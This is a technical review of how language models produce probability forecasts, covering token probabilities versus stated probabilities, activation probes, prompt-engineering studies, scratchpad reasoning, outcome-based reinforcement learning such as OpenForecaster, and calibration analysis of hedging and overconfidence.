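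Toney and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about situations with known odds, such as rolling a six-sided die. The models' answers were always valid, but their token probabilities consistently departed from the known odds. This fits the argument, though picking a random number is a different task from forecasting an election.

The argument applies to ideal training, so the token probabilities of real models may still contain information. An event may well be less likely when a model gives "No" much more probability than "Yes" than when it gives "No" only slightly more. A developer could use past outcomes to fit a correction that converts these token probabilities into forecasts. The correction would fail only if training had removed the differences entirely, so that the model gave "Yes" all its probability whether an event had a 55% or a 95% chance.

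Developers can also train the token probability to be a forecast. Sicilia and colleagues did this in 2024 with unfinished conversations from eight negotiation datasets. They asked, for example, whether two people would reach a deal or whether an argument would turn into a personal attack. They trained the model to maximise the log of the probability it gave to "yes" when the event happened and to "no" when it didn't. This is the log score, which is proper, so the expected score is highest when P(Yes) equals the true chance. They trained other models to state a probability, using the same score as a reward.

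The two kinds of training can produce very different forecasts. Sicilia and colleagues give two examples of arguments between editors, both of which ended in conflict. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with trained token probabilities gave 72% and 27%, while the version trained to state its probabilities gave 64% and 66%. Two examples can't show which method is better, and the models are now several generations old. The work is mainly useful for showing that P(Yes) can be a sound forecast after the right training.

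Wagner and Abend allow for this, since their objection applies only to models without a specially trained probability estimator. However, the abstract of their 2026 conference version, *Position*, calls stated probabilities the only theoretically sound method. That claim is too strong, because a P(Yes) trained on outcomes with a proper score is also sound. For an ordinary chat model, their advice to use stated probabilities is reasonable. They accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but a developer can improve the calibration by improving the model, without changing what its tokens are supposed to mean.

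### Written reasoning comes before the token

Most current forecasting systems let the model reason in a scratchpad before it answers, which makes the token probabilities of the final answer much less informative. If the scratchpad ends with "so I would put this at about 12%", the model will give "12" nearly all the probability when it writes the final answer. That high probability reflects how well the answer fits the scratchpad.

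Much of the model's uncertainty lies in which scratchpad it happened to write. If r stands for a possible scratchpad, the full probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r),

with the sum running over all possible scratchpads. A single run reveals only one of the terms. Estimating the sum takes many runs, and a developer who has paid for those can average the stated probabilities instead.

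Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran into this problem with open-ended forecasting questions, where the model has to name a place, person or organisation. One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, often drafted its answer in its scratchpad. Only 423 of 2,960 runs had both a usable confidence statement and reasoning that didn't contain a draft answer.

They also measured the effect of the scratchpad in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. They compared the probabilities it gave the possible answers when made to answer at once with those it gave after reasoning. The leading answer became more probable on 67% of questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 72% of the time and corrected it only 4% of the time. A high token probability after reasoning is therefore weak evidence that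 an answer is right.

Token probabilities work better when they are read before the model reasons. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable immediate answers, rescaled their probabilities pᵢ to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. When they divided 302 test questions into thirds by entropy, the immediate answer was right on about 54% of the lowest third, 35% of the middle third and 9% of the highest third.

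So these token probabilities are a good guide to which questions the model can answer. They are still badly calibrated as probabilities of being right. In the lowest third, the model put most of its weight on one answer and was wrong nearly half the time. A developer can still use them to rank questions by how likely the model is to answer correctly. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier on the entropy and similar measures to decide when the model could skip its scratchpad. This cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy, and it worked better than a rule based on the model's stated confidence.

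### Two tests on forecasts

Soru and Marshall report the more impressive result for token probabilities. In February 2024 their system generated 150 possible events on 15 topics, using trends extracted from about 45,000 news articles. Another part of the system looked up relevant trends and headlines for each event, then calculated the weighted average and spread from GPT-4o's token probabilities. In October 2024 a fact-checking program recorded which events had happened, and the researchers confirmed its results by hand.

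On 72 test events, the full system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. That is a 21% reduction, although the paper reports 19%. But the full system also used news and a correction fitted to the outcomes of the other events. The researchers didn't test the system with each part removed in turn, so the improvement can't be attributed to token probabilities.

The weighted average alone probably accounts for little of the improvement. Averaging would improve the Brier score by 0.05 over a single random draw only if the candidate numbers typically had a spread of about 22 points. The correction could help just by learning how often the events the system invents come true, and the headlines could help because they contain news.

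Later news may also have leaked into the forecasts. The system invented the events in February, but it must have calculated these probabilities later, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. Soru and Marshall don't say whether they restricted the news search to articles from before the forecasting date.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compares the two methods more directly, using a test called EvolveCast. The test contains 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters made forecasts with and without the news, and the researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They obtained the models' forecasts in two ways, from a stated score on a 1–10 scale and from the mean token probability of the answer.

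Neither method did well. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, moved in the same direction as the crowd on 35.3% of the pairs with its stated scores and 34.4% with its token probabilities. The possible directions were up, down and no change, so a random guess would match a third of the time. Most of the other models did worse than chance. On average, every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after reading the news than before.

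Stated scores did better than token probabilities for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point. The researchers reasonably conclude that neither method was clearly better. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because they counted any movement in a stated score as a change but ignored movements of less than five points in a token probability.

EvolveCast also doesn't settle whether token probabilities forecast better than stated ones, because it measures agreement with a human crowd rather than accuracy. A model that correctly disagreed with the crowd would score worse. Mean token probability is also the least suitable of the four quantities for a yes/no forecast, since it is higher when the wording is more predictable. A more informative test would score P(Yes) or the weighted average against outcomes, using the same evidence as the stated forecast.

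### The prompt can decide the comparison

Question answering offers more evidence on stated and token confidence, but the results conflict. Kim and Kang note that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token confidence was better on less common questions. Kim and Kang show that the result can depend on where a researcher reads the token probabilities.

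Kim and Kang asked five open models questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a short answer and a probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then measured the token probabilities of that answer, changing only the text that preceded it. The answer, the stated probability and the correctness verdict stayed the same. In one version the preceding text was just the question, and in another it was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

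The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The ranking of the answers by score also changed. Kim and Kang measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
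| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence appears better than token scores at separating right answers from wrong ones when the token scores are read after the bare question, but worse when they are read after the original prompt. For AUROC, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than chance could explain. It also changed in 8 combinations for calibration error, even though the averages in the table barely differ.

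The calibration averages don't show that the two prompts usually led to errors in opposite directions. The token scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The better prompt for calibration therefore depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt was better in 8 of 10 cases when accuracy was above 50%, and in none when it was below 50%. A calibration result from easy questions may therefore reverse on hard ones.

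Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to give only a short answer had a large effect, even when the prompt didn't ask for a probability, while moving the label "Answer:" had almost none. The shift also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

Stated confidence also had problems. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' confidence averaged only 5.6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. On one dataset, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 11.4 points.

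Kim and Kang didn't test forecasts, closed models or answers that followed written reasoning, so their numbers don't carry over directly. But developers should probably still measure token probabilities with the same prompt that the forecasting system uses, and refit any correction when the prompt changes.

### Reading the activations instead

Instead of relying on the model's output, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from them. It combines a summary of the activations, h, with learned weights w and a constant b:

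confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The model itself doesn't change. Training a probe requires access to the activations, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller model from the same family as the 32-billion-parameter one. The probes learned to predict whether another language model had judged each of the forecaster's answers correct. The best-performing type of probe summarises how activations vary together across the text, and the researchers applied it at layer 21 of 36.

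The test of the probe covered 302 questions, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terrorism charge, with ten runs per question. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The stated numbers were fairly accurate below 50% but much too high above it. When the model stated about 93% confidence, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, they were right only 44% of the time.

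The researchers also applied the probe to questions from two other news sources and trained new probes on two general-purpose GLM models. The table gives expected calibration errors.

| Model and questions | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
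| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, main test | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated probabilities in every comparison, though the advantage was smaller on the outside questions. On the main test, the Eternis probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated probabilities did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). The GLM probes ranked answers better than the stated probabilities did. When Sarfati and colleagues removed runs in which the scratchpad had revealed the answer or the probability, this ranking advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash.

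The probe for the Eternis model was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, whereas the stated probabilities it was compared with were uncorrected. That is a simpler explanation for the probe's better calibration than the one the paper's title suggests, which is that models contain information missing from their stated answers. The probe and the stated probabilities ranked the answers about equally well, so fitting a curve to the same outcomes might have fixed most of the calibration error in the stated probabilities. The paper doesn't report how the probe compares with stated probabilities corrected this way on forecasts.

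It does report one for competition mathematics, with mixed results. For a Qwen model trained to state calibrated confidence, corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). For the original Qwen model, the probe had a far lower calibration error than corrected token probabilities (0.083 against 0.270). In both models, the probe was also better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If that holds for forecasting, activations would be a better source of confidence than token probabilities. It may not hold, because a model can check its answer to a mathematics problem but can't check a prediction about a future event.

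These probes also predict whether an open-ended answer is correct, which is slightly different from the chance of a yes/no event. Subtracting the confidence from 1 when the answer is "No" could convert it to the event's probability, but Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this. They also have an interest in the result, since Eternis built the forecaster and co-wrote the paper with Goodfire, whose interpretability software ran the experiments.

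Probes may also help reveal which evidence influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompts, and the stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs, so a reader would have had no sign that the article mattered. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. However, because the stated probability also moved, rerunning the model without the article would reveal the article's influence without a probe.

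## Do prompts and written reasoning improve forecasts?

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to change a model's forecasts. A developer can tell the model to start from a base rate, argue both sides or behave like a superforecaster. In tests so far, most of these instructions have made little measurable difference, and a few have clearly made forecasts worse. Training a model on how past questions resolved can change its stated probabilities much more.

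### Thirty-eight prompts, one hundred questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the training cutoffs of the four models tested: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt only asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 prompts tried one idea, and none supplied news.

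The table shows some results from the main analysis, which accounts for differences between questions and between models. A negative number means a better Brier score than the control.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
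| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| You are a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Your forecast will get a Brier score (with an explanation) | +0.006 |
| Don't favour round numbers unnecessarily | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning, updating on each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Write five candidate answers and select the most promising | +0.033 |

With 37 comparisons, about two would look significant at the 5% level even if no prompt had any effect. Schoenegger and colleagues allowed for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/37, where k is its position in the list. Only the results up to that point count as significant. In the main analysis, the Bayesian and five-candidate prompts remained significant after the correction, and both made forecasts worse.

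The evidence for the helpful prompts looked stronger in a simpler analysis, where the improvements from asking about 100 similar cases, starting from base rates and stating a general principle first all remained significant after correction. But this analysis treated four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence. Models tend to be wrong about the same questions, so the main analysis deserves more weight.

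Schoenegger and colleagues appear to have applied the correction to their p-values twice, which makes the helpful prompts look weaker than they are. The estimate for the 100-cases prompt is 2.56 standard errors below zero, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.010. Correcting that once gives 0.128, but they list 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one. The conclusion doesn't change, because 0.128 isn't significant either.

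They call the effect of prompting negligible, which is a little too strong, because a hundred questions are too few to distinguish a useful gain from none. The 95% interval for the 100-cases prompt, not corrected for multiple comparisons, runs from an improvement of about 0.003 to one of 0.025. The upper end is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025, which was 0.020.

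The small gains may be due to luck. In the simpler analysis, 25 of the 37 prompts had a better average score than the control, including one that only told the model to repeat the question. Every prompt was compared with the same control forecasts, so if those scored badly by chance, most prompts would look better in comparison. Another possible explanation is that any extra text helps slightly.

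A second study used the same questions, added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and tried 18 longer prompts. Combining the base-rate and step-by-step instructions did not improve forecasts. A prompt that combined the most promising ideas from research on human forecasters improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. Prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators did no better.

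The only significant result came from a prompt that superforecasters wrote, which worsened the score by 0.023. It told the model to give odds, invent two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then give a final figure. Evidently, models can't always carry out a procedure well just because skilled people recommend it.

Some evidence from live competition suggests that calculating base rates improves forecasts. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, 40% of those behind the top 15 prize-winning bots said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half of the winners. This difference may partly arise because developers who calculate base rates rigorously are probably careful about other things too.

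### Why Bayesian instructions might hurt

Bayesian reasoning did poorly even though it is the standard way to update a probability on evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of the calculation without the reasoning behind it. One way that could happen is double counting. Suppose a model starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and lists three reasons for yes, each of which it considers twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Doubling the odds three times gives 2 to 1, or 67%. If the three reasons are the same reason in different words, the odds should double only once, to 1 to 2, or 33%.

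The forecasts fit this explanation. With the Bayesian prompt, they were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. This was further than with any other prompt, yet the forecasts were less accurate. In its own experiments, Metaculus also found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse, though it tested only a few.

Models can do the arithmetic when they are given the numbers. Jhang gave models problems in which, for example, 10% of cases are positive and a test flags 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. A flagged case then has a 50% chance of being positive. When the prompt told the models to break the calculation into short steps, almost all the error disappeared. Forecasting questions rarely include such figures, so the model has to make them up.

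### Several estimates in one answer

The worst prompt in the table asked for five candidate answers. Another prompt asked for three answers reached by different lines of reasoning, and then for the most consistent one. It also did slightly worse than the control, but the difference was not significant.

Jhang's November 2026 study is the most detailed test of asking for several numbers, although it used judgement problems rather than forecasting questions. Asking for weighted estimates increased the error on probability calculations. It also increased the error by 2.05 percentage points on problems that described the same quantity in two ways, and widened the gap between a model's answers to the two descriptions by 3.88 points.

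An earlier stage of the study compared asking for one estimate with asking for five, across six model configurations. Of the 45 tests that Jhang had specified in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had decided would matter. When GPT-OSS-120B was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, its answers were further below 100% if it had to give five estimates instead of one.

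That result may arise because no estimate can exceed 100%, so if the five differ, their average must be below 100%. Similarly, their average must be above zero, which is a drawback for forecasting because many events are very unlikely. Five estimates in one reply also influence one another, unlike estimates from five separate runs. Asking for one number seems better for a single forecast.

### Prompts that software writes

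People may be bad at guessing which instructions help. In June 2025, Wilson used software to search for them. An optimiser generated prompts, tested them on 112 questions and kept the best, which Wilson compared with Metaculus's standard prompt on 230 other questions.

The questions didn't need to have resolved, because Wilson scored the forecasts against the Metaculus community's prediction. If the community's probability is c and the model's is p, the expected score is

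100 × [c log₂ p + (1 − c) log₂(1 − p) + 1].

A forecast of 50% always scores zero. If the community forecast is 80%, a model forecast of 80% scores 27.8, and one of 95% scores 7.6. Copying the community forecasts would have averaged 38.8 on the test questions. The table gives the scores with their 90% margins of error.

| Model | Standard prompt | Optimised prompt 1 | Optimised prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
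| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

The smallest model gained most, perhaps because it initially scored worse than always answering 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, did no better with either optimised prompt. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on setting teams against each other. These prompts also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but not Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. Wilson tentatively concludes that an optimised prompt transfers better between models from the same company.

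The gain for GPT-4.1 disappeared in its first live test. Metaculus reported in a May 2026 follow-up that GPT-4.1 averaged +2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt in the autumn 2025 tournament, compared with +4.71 with the standard prompt. Each bot answered about 350 questions. One possible reason is that the optimiser rewarded agreement with the community, even when the community was wrong or hadn't yet accounted for recent news. Another possible reason is that the optimiser scored single forecasts, whereas Metaculus's live bots pool several.

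The two-point difference may be luck. In the spring 2026 tournament, on a similar number of questions, the 95% intervals for Metaculus's leading house bots mostly extended three or four points each way. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh of the 65 house bots that season, averaging 6.84. No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt was in the top twelve, and the twelfth bot averaged 5.89. The autumn result is therefore weak evidence that optimised prompts do harm, though it is still good evidence against trusting a score based on the crowd.

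The choice of model has mattered much more than the prompt. Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus's GPT-4o bot came fourth in the tournament for the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next quarter, and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. Its prompt barely changed over that time. An o1 bot with essentially the same prompt came first in the 2025 tournament.

Other searches for a better prompt have also found little improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an evolutionary search barely affected accuracy. But in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), models given the same news articles made worse forecasts when asked to tell the future as a story than when asked the question directly.

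### What a scratchpad does

Everything a model has written becomes part of the input for its next token. Arguments it writes in a scratchpad before giving a probability can therefore affect that probability, but an explanation written afterward can't.

Later researchers have reused the scratchpad from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The scratchpad was the reasoning stage of a larger system. In earlier stages, one prompt had a model write search queries, a news service returned articles, and another prompt had a model rate their relevance.

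The scratchpad first instructs the model to restate the question. For the OpenAI question, the restatement should specify whether a confidential draft S-1 counts. The model then gives reasons the answer might be no, such as the short time left, and reasons it might be yes, such as reports that the company has hired banks. It weighs these and writes a first probability, say 15%. Finally, it considers whether that figure is too confident or not confident enough, and gives a final answer.

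The last step asks the model to correct itself without new information, which can work only if the model recognises its own errors better on a second look. Schoenegger and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar instruction. Telling models to review their reasoning for mistakes changed the Brier score by −0.004, and warning them about overconfidence changed it by 0.000.

Halawi and colleagues also trained a model on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the market's. Selecting many examples this way can teach a model to be overconfident. If the market probability is 60% and the event happens, reasoning that ends at 95% beats the market even if 65% was the sensible answer.

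According to Levy, the system approached the human crowd's accuracy on questions chosen to suit it, such as those where people were very uncertain. Levy also notes that Halawi and colleagues, like him, found that changing the prompt made little difference. This suggests that the search and training stages contributed more than the exact wording of the scratchpad.

### Does the scratchpad still matter?

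ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard includes models run with zero-shot prompts, which ask for the probability straight away, and scratchpad prompts, which ask for reasoning first. The second study by Schoenegger and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of prompt by giving a zero-shot control and the Halawi scratchpad to the same six models on the same ForecastBench questions. The scratchpad's Brier score was worse by 0.003 (95% interval roughly −0.007 to 0.013). In the first study, the shorter instruction to reason step by step improved the score by 0.011, but the improvement wasn't significant after correction.

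The control prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so some models may have explained themselves anyway, which would shrink the difference. Models such as o1 write hidden reasoning before every answer, even with a "zero-shot" prompt, so the distinction between forecasting with and without reasoning largely disappears for them. Schoenegger and colleagues found largely the same pattern of prompt effects in these models as in the others.

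Hidden reasoning also gave o1 no visible advantage on those questions. Across all the prompts in the second study, o1 had a Brier score of 0.216 and GPT-4o had 0.208. Both models have a stated cutoff of October 2023. Yet in Metaculus's live tournament in early 2025, the o1 bot came first and the GPT-4o bot came second to last. The tournament bots had recent news, while the models in the prompt study had only the question. Reasoning may help mainly when there is evidence to weigh, although o1 and GPT-4o differ in other ways.

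A better test for current models is to vary how much they reason and keep everything else the same. The spring 2026 results from Metaculus include two such comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.94 points with a high reasoning setting and 6.20 without it, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 with it and 6.47 without it. Metaculus's standard prompt made all four bots write out some reasoning, so the high setting added to the reasoning already in their answers.

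Both differences favour more reasoning, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily. On a yes/no question, a gap of 2.7 points means the true outcome gets about 3% more probability in relative terms, such as 51.4% instead of 50%. The benefit is probably real but small, and it will vary by question. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model could skip its scratchpad on many questions without measurable loss.

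### How training on outcomes changes the number

Unlike prompting, training can reward a model for good calibration instead of just requesting it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. When the reward is the negative of the Brier score, −(p − outcome)², the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

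Suppose a model says 60% for a group of similar events that happen 70% of the time. Each event that happens pushes the forecast p up with a strength of 2(1 − p), and each one that doesn't pushes it down with a strength of 2p. At 60%, the average push is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.20, so the forecast rises until it reaches 70%, where the upward and downward pushes cancel out.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, can upset this balance. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the attempts are close together, this division makes every push about the same size, whether p is high or low. For an event with a 70% chance, training then pushes the forecast up seven times for every three times it pushes it down, so the forecast drifts towards 100%. Levy cites a 2025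 paper by Bereket and Leskovec that found this overconfidence and showed that removing the division improves calibration.

Luck is another obstacle, because individual outcomes are noisy feedback. Levy measured its effect using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He rewarded one copy of a small Qwen model for getting close to the true answer. For a second copy, he replaced the answer with either 100 or 0 at random, using the true answer as the percentage chance of 100. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the right answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for correct formatting, scored 67.5%, slightly better than the copy trained on random outcomes.

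When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real resolved questions, the models ended up answering 50% to everything. He then trained them on Polymarket prices instead, which are much less noisy than outcomes. The table shows how far the models' forecasts were from those prices, measured by cross-entropy, which is the expected log score if the price is the true probability. Lower is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
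|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | not trained |

Levy emphasises that the small models overtook Claude after training, but always answering 50% would score 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which is better than the untrained Qwen models and only slightly worse than Claude. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to avoid confident mistakes. The scores also measure agreement with the market rather than accuracy. When Levy supplied longer news summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

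Bad evidence also still misled the trained models. One news summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire market had already resolved yes, and a trained model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was below 1%.

### OpenForecaster

Training on outcomes can work with more data. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 questions that software had generated from news articles, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and called the result OpenForecaster 8B. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

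Most of the questions are open-ended, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, so higher is better and zero confidence always scores zero. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected score is

c(2q − q²) − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q².

This is highest when q = c, where it equals c², so this score is proper too.

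This reward alone gives the model little reason to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than giving up. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. Chandak and colleagues reduced this to about 4% by adding one point for a correct answer, which raises that maximum to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the best probability to state is still c. Rewarding only correct answers gave the model no reason to state an honest probability, and its calibration became so poor that it scored below zero.

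In one of their experiments, tested on 207 questions from July 2025 articles in *The Guardian*, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the adapted Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086. The rise in accuracy is modest, at about six more correct answers. Lower confidence alone could account for about half the improvement in the Brier score, because the original model would have scored 0.193² = 0.037 if it had given every answer a probability of 19.3%, matching its accuracy.

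Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, but adding yes/no questions to the training data did. The final model, OpenForecaster 8B, had a better adapted Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 open-ended test questions, but GPT-OSS-120B was still clearly better on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

Better-calibrated models didn't always score better. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to imitate reasoning written by xAI's Grok-3-Mini, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The resulting model was more accurate and much better calibrated than OpenForecaster, but its adapted Brier score was slightly worse, presumably because its probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones less clearly.

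The effect on coherence was mixed too. Chandak and colleagues say in their main text that training reduced a measure of exploitable inconsistency by 44%, but their detailed results show an average reduction of 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The trained model became much more consistent about combinations such as "A and B" but less consistent about an event and its opposite, where the measure rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

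## Do language models hedge toward the middle?

Some developers move their models' forecasts away from 50% because they believe language models are too cautious. Other researchers report that similar models are overconfident. Deciding between these views requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

### The slope-and-intercept test

The test compares forecasts with outcomes on the log-odds scale. If p is the forecast and q is the share of events with that forecast that happen, the analyst fits

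ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is a logistic regression, which works directly from yes and no outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to sort the forecasts into bins.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are too close to 50%. With a slope of 1.5, events given 80% happen 89% of the time, and events given 20% happen 11% of the time. A slope below 1 means they are overconfident. With a slope of 0.5, events given 80% happen only 67% of the time.

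The intercept, a, measures a lean toward yes or no. A forecast of 50% is zero on the log-odds scale, so a gives the log odds of the events that received 50%. If a is −0.4, those events happen 40% of the time, so the forecasts lean toward yes.

A lean toward no can look like hedging. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, two Claude Sonnet models prompted to forecast by telling a story gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The paper calls this extreme underconfidence. But a slope can't move a forecast of 50%, because it multiplies the log-odds, which are zero at 50%. The test would therefore register the gap as a lean toward no. The paper also found overconfidence in Qwen-32B, which was close to certain about events that happened half the time.

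Slopes above 1 also occur in prediction markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits slopes to market prices and finds values between 0.93 and 1.83 for political markets, depending on how long the market has left to run. A political contract priced at 70 cents one week before it resolved had about an 83% chance of paying out. On Polymarket, the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for sport. A model that copies the market's political forecasts may therefore be hedging, and one whose forecasts are closer to 50% than the market's may be hedging even more. Measuring how much either model hedges requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

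### The case for hedging

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that language models are biased toward 50%. They write that a model might give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, and 95% to an event that is certain to happen. They add that changing the prompt mostly failed to fix this. They work at a lab belonging to the investment firm Bridgewater, and their system searches the news, combines ten forecasts and extremizes the result.

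Their appendix illustrates the bias with two examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3. One question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would have a higher total return on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July, which it did. The model estimated that returns had historically been positive in roughly 61% of months. It started at 62%, considered risks such as less supportive Federal Reserve policy, and settled on 60%.

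The event's occurrence doesn't make the 61% forecast a hedge, because events with that probability should happen about three times in five. To show hedging, Alur and colleagues would need evidence that supported a much higher probability. The only evidence in the reasoning is a small advantage from interest income and a possible rate cut that the market had already priced in.

The other example is better. The question was whether the Brazilian swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August 2024. o3 used the record's 14-year survival to estimate a chance of about 0.13% that someone would break it in a given week. It then allowed for swimmers breaking records at major meets, which was sensible because the Paris Olympics fell within the period. Finally, it cut its forecast from 98% to 97%, explicitly "to hedge" against unknowns, some of which it had just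 listed.

The last cut was hedging, since no new evidence supported it. If 98% was right, answering 97% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Two examples also can't show how common such hedging is, especially when the people who chose them were looking for it.

Alur and colleagues say the bias probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, suggests that the same training causes overconfidence, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Neither paper tests its explanation. Both are plausible, which is a good reason not to infer the direction of a model's errors from how developers trained it.

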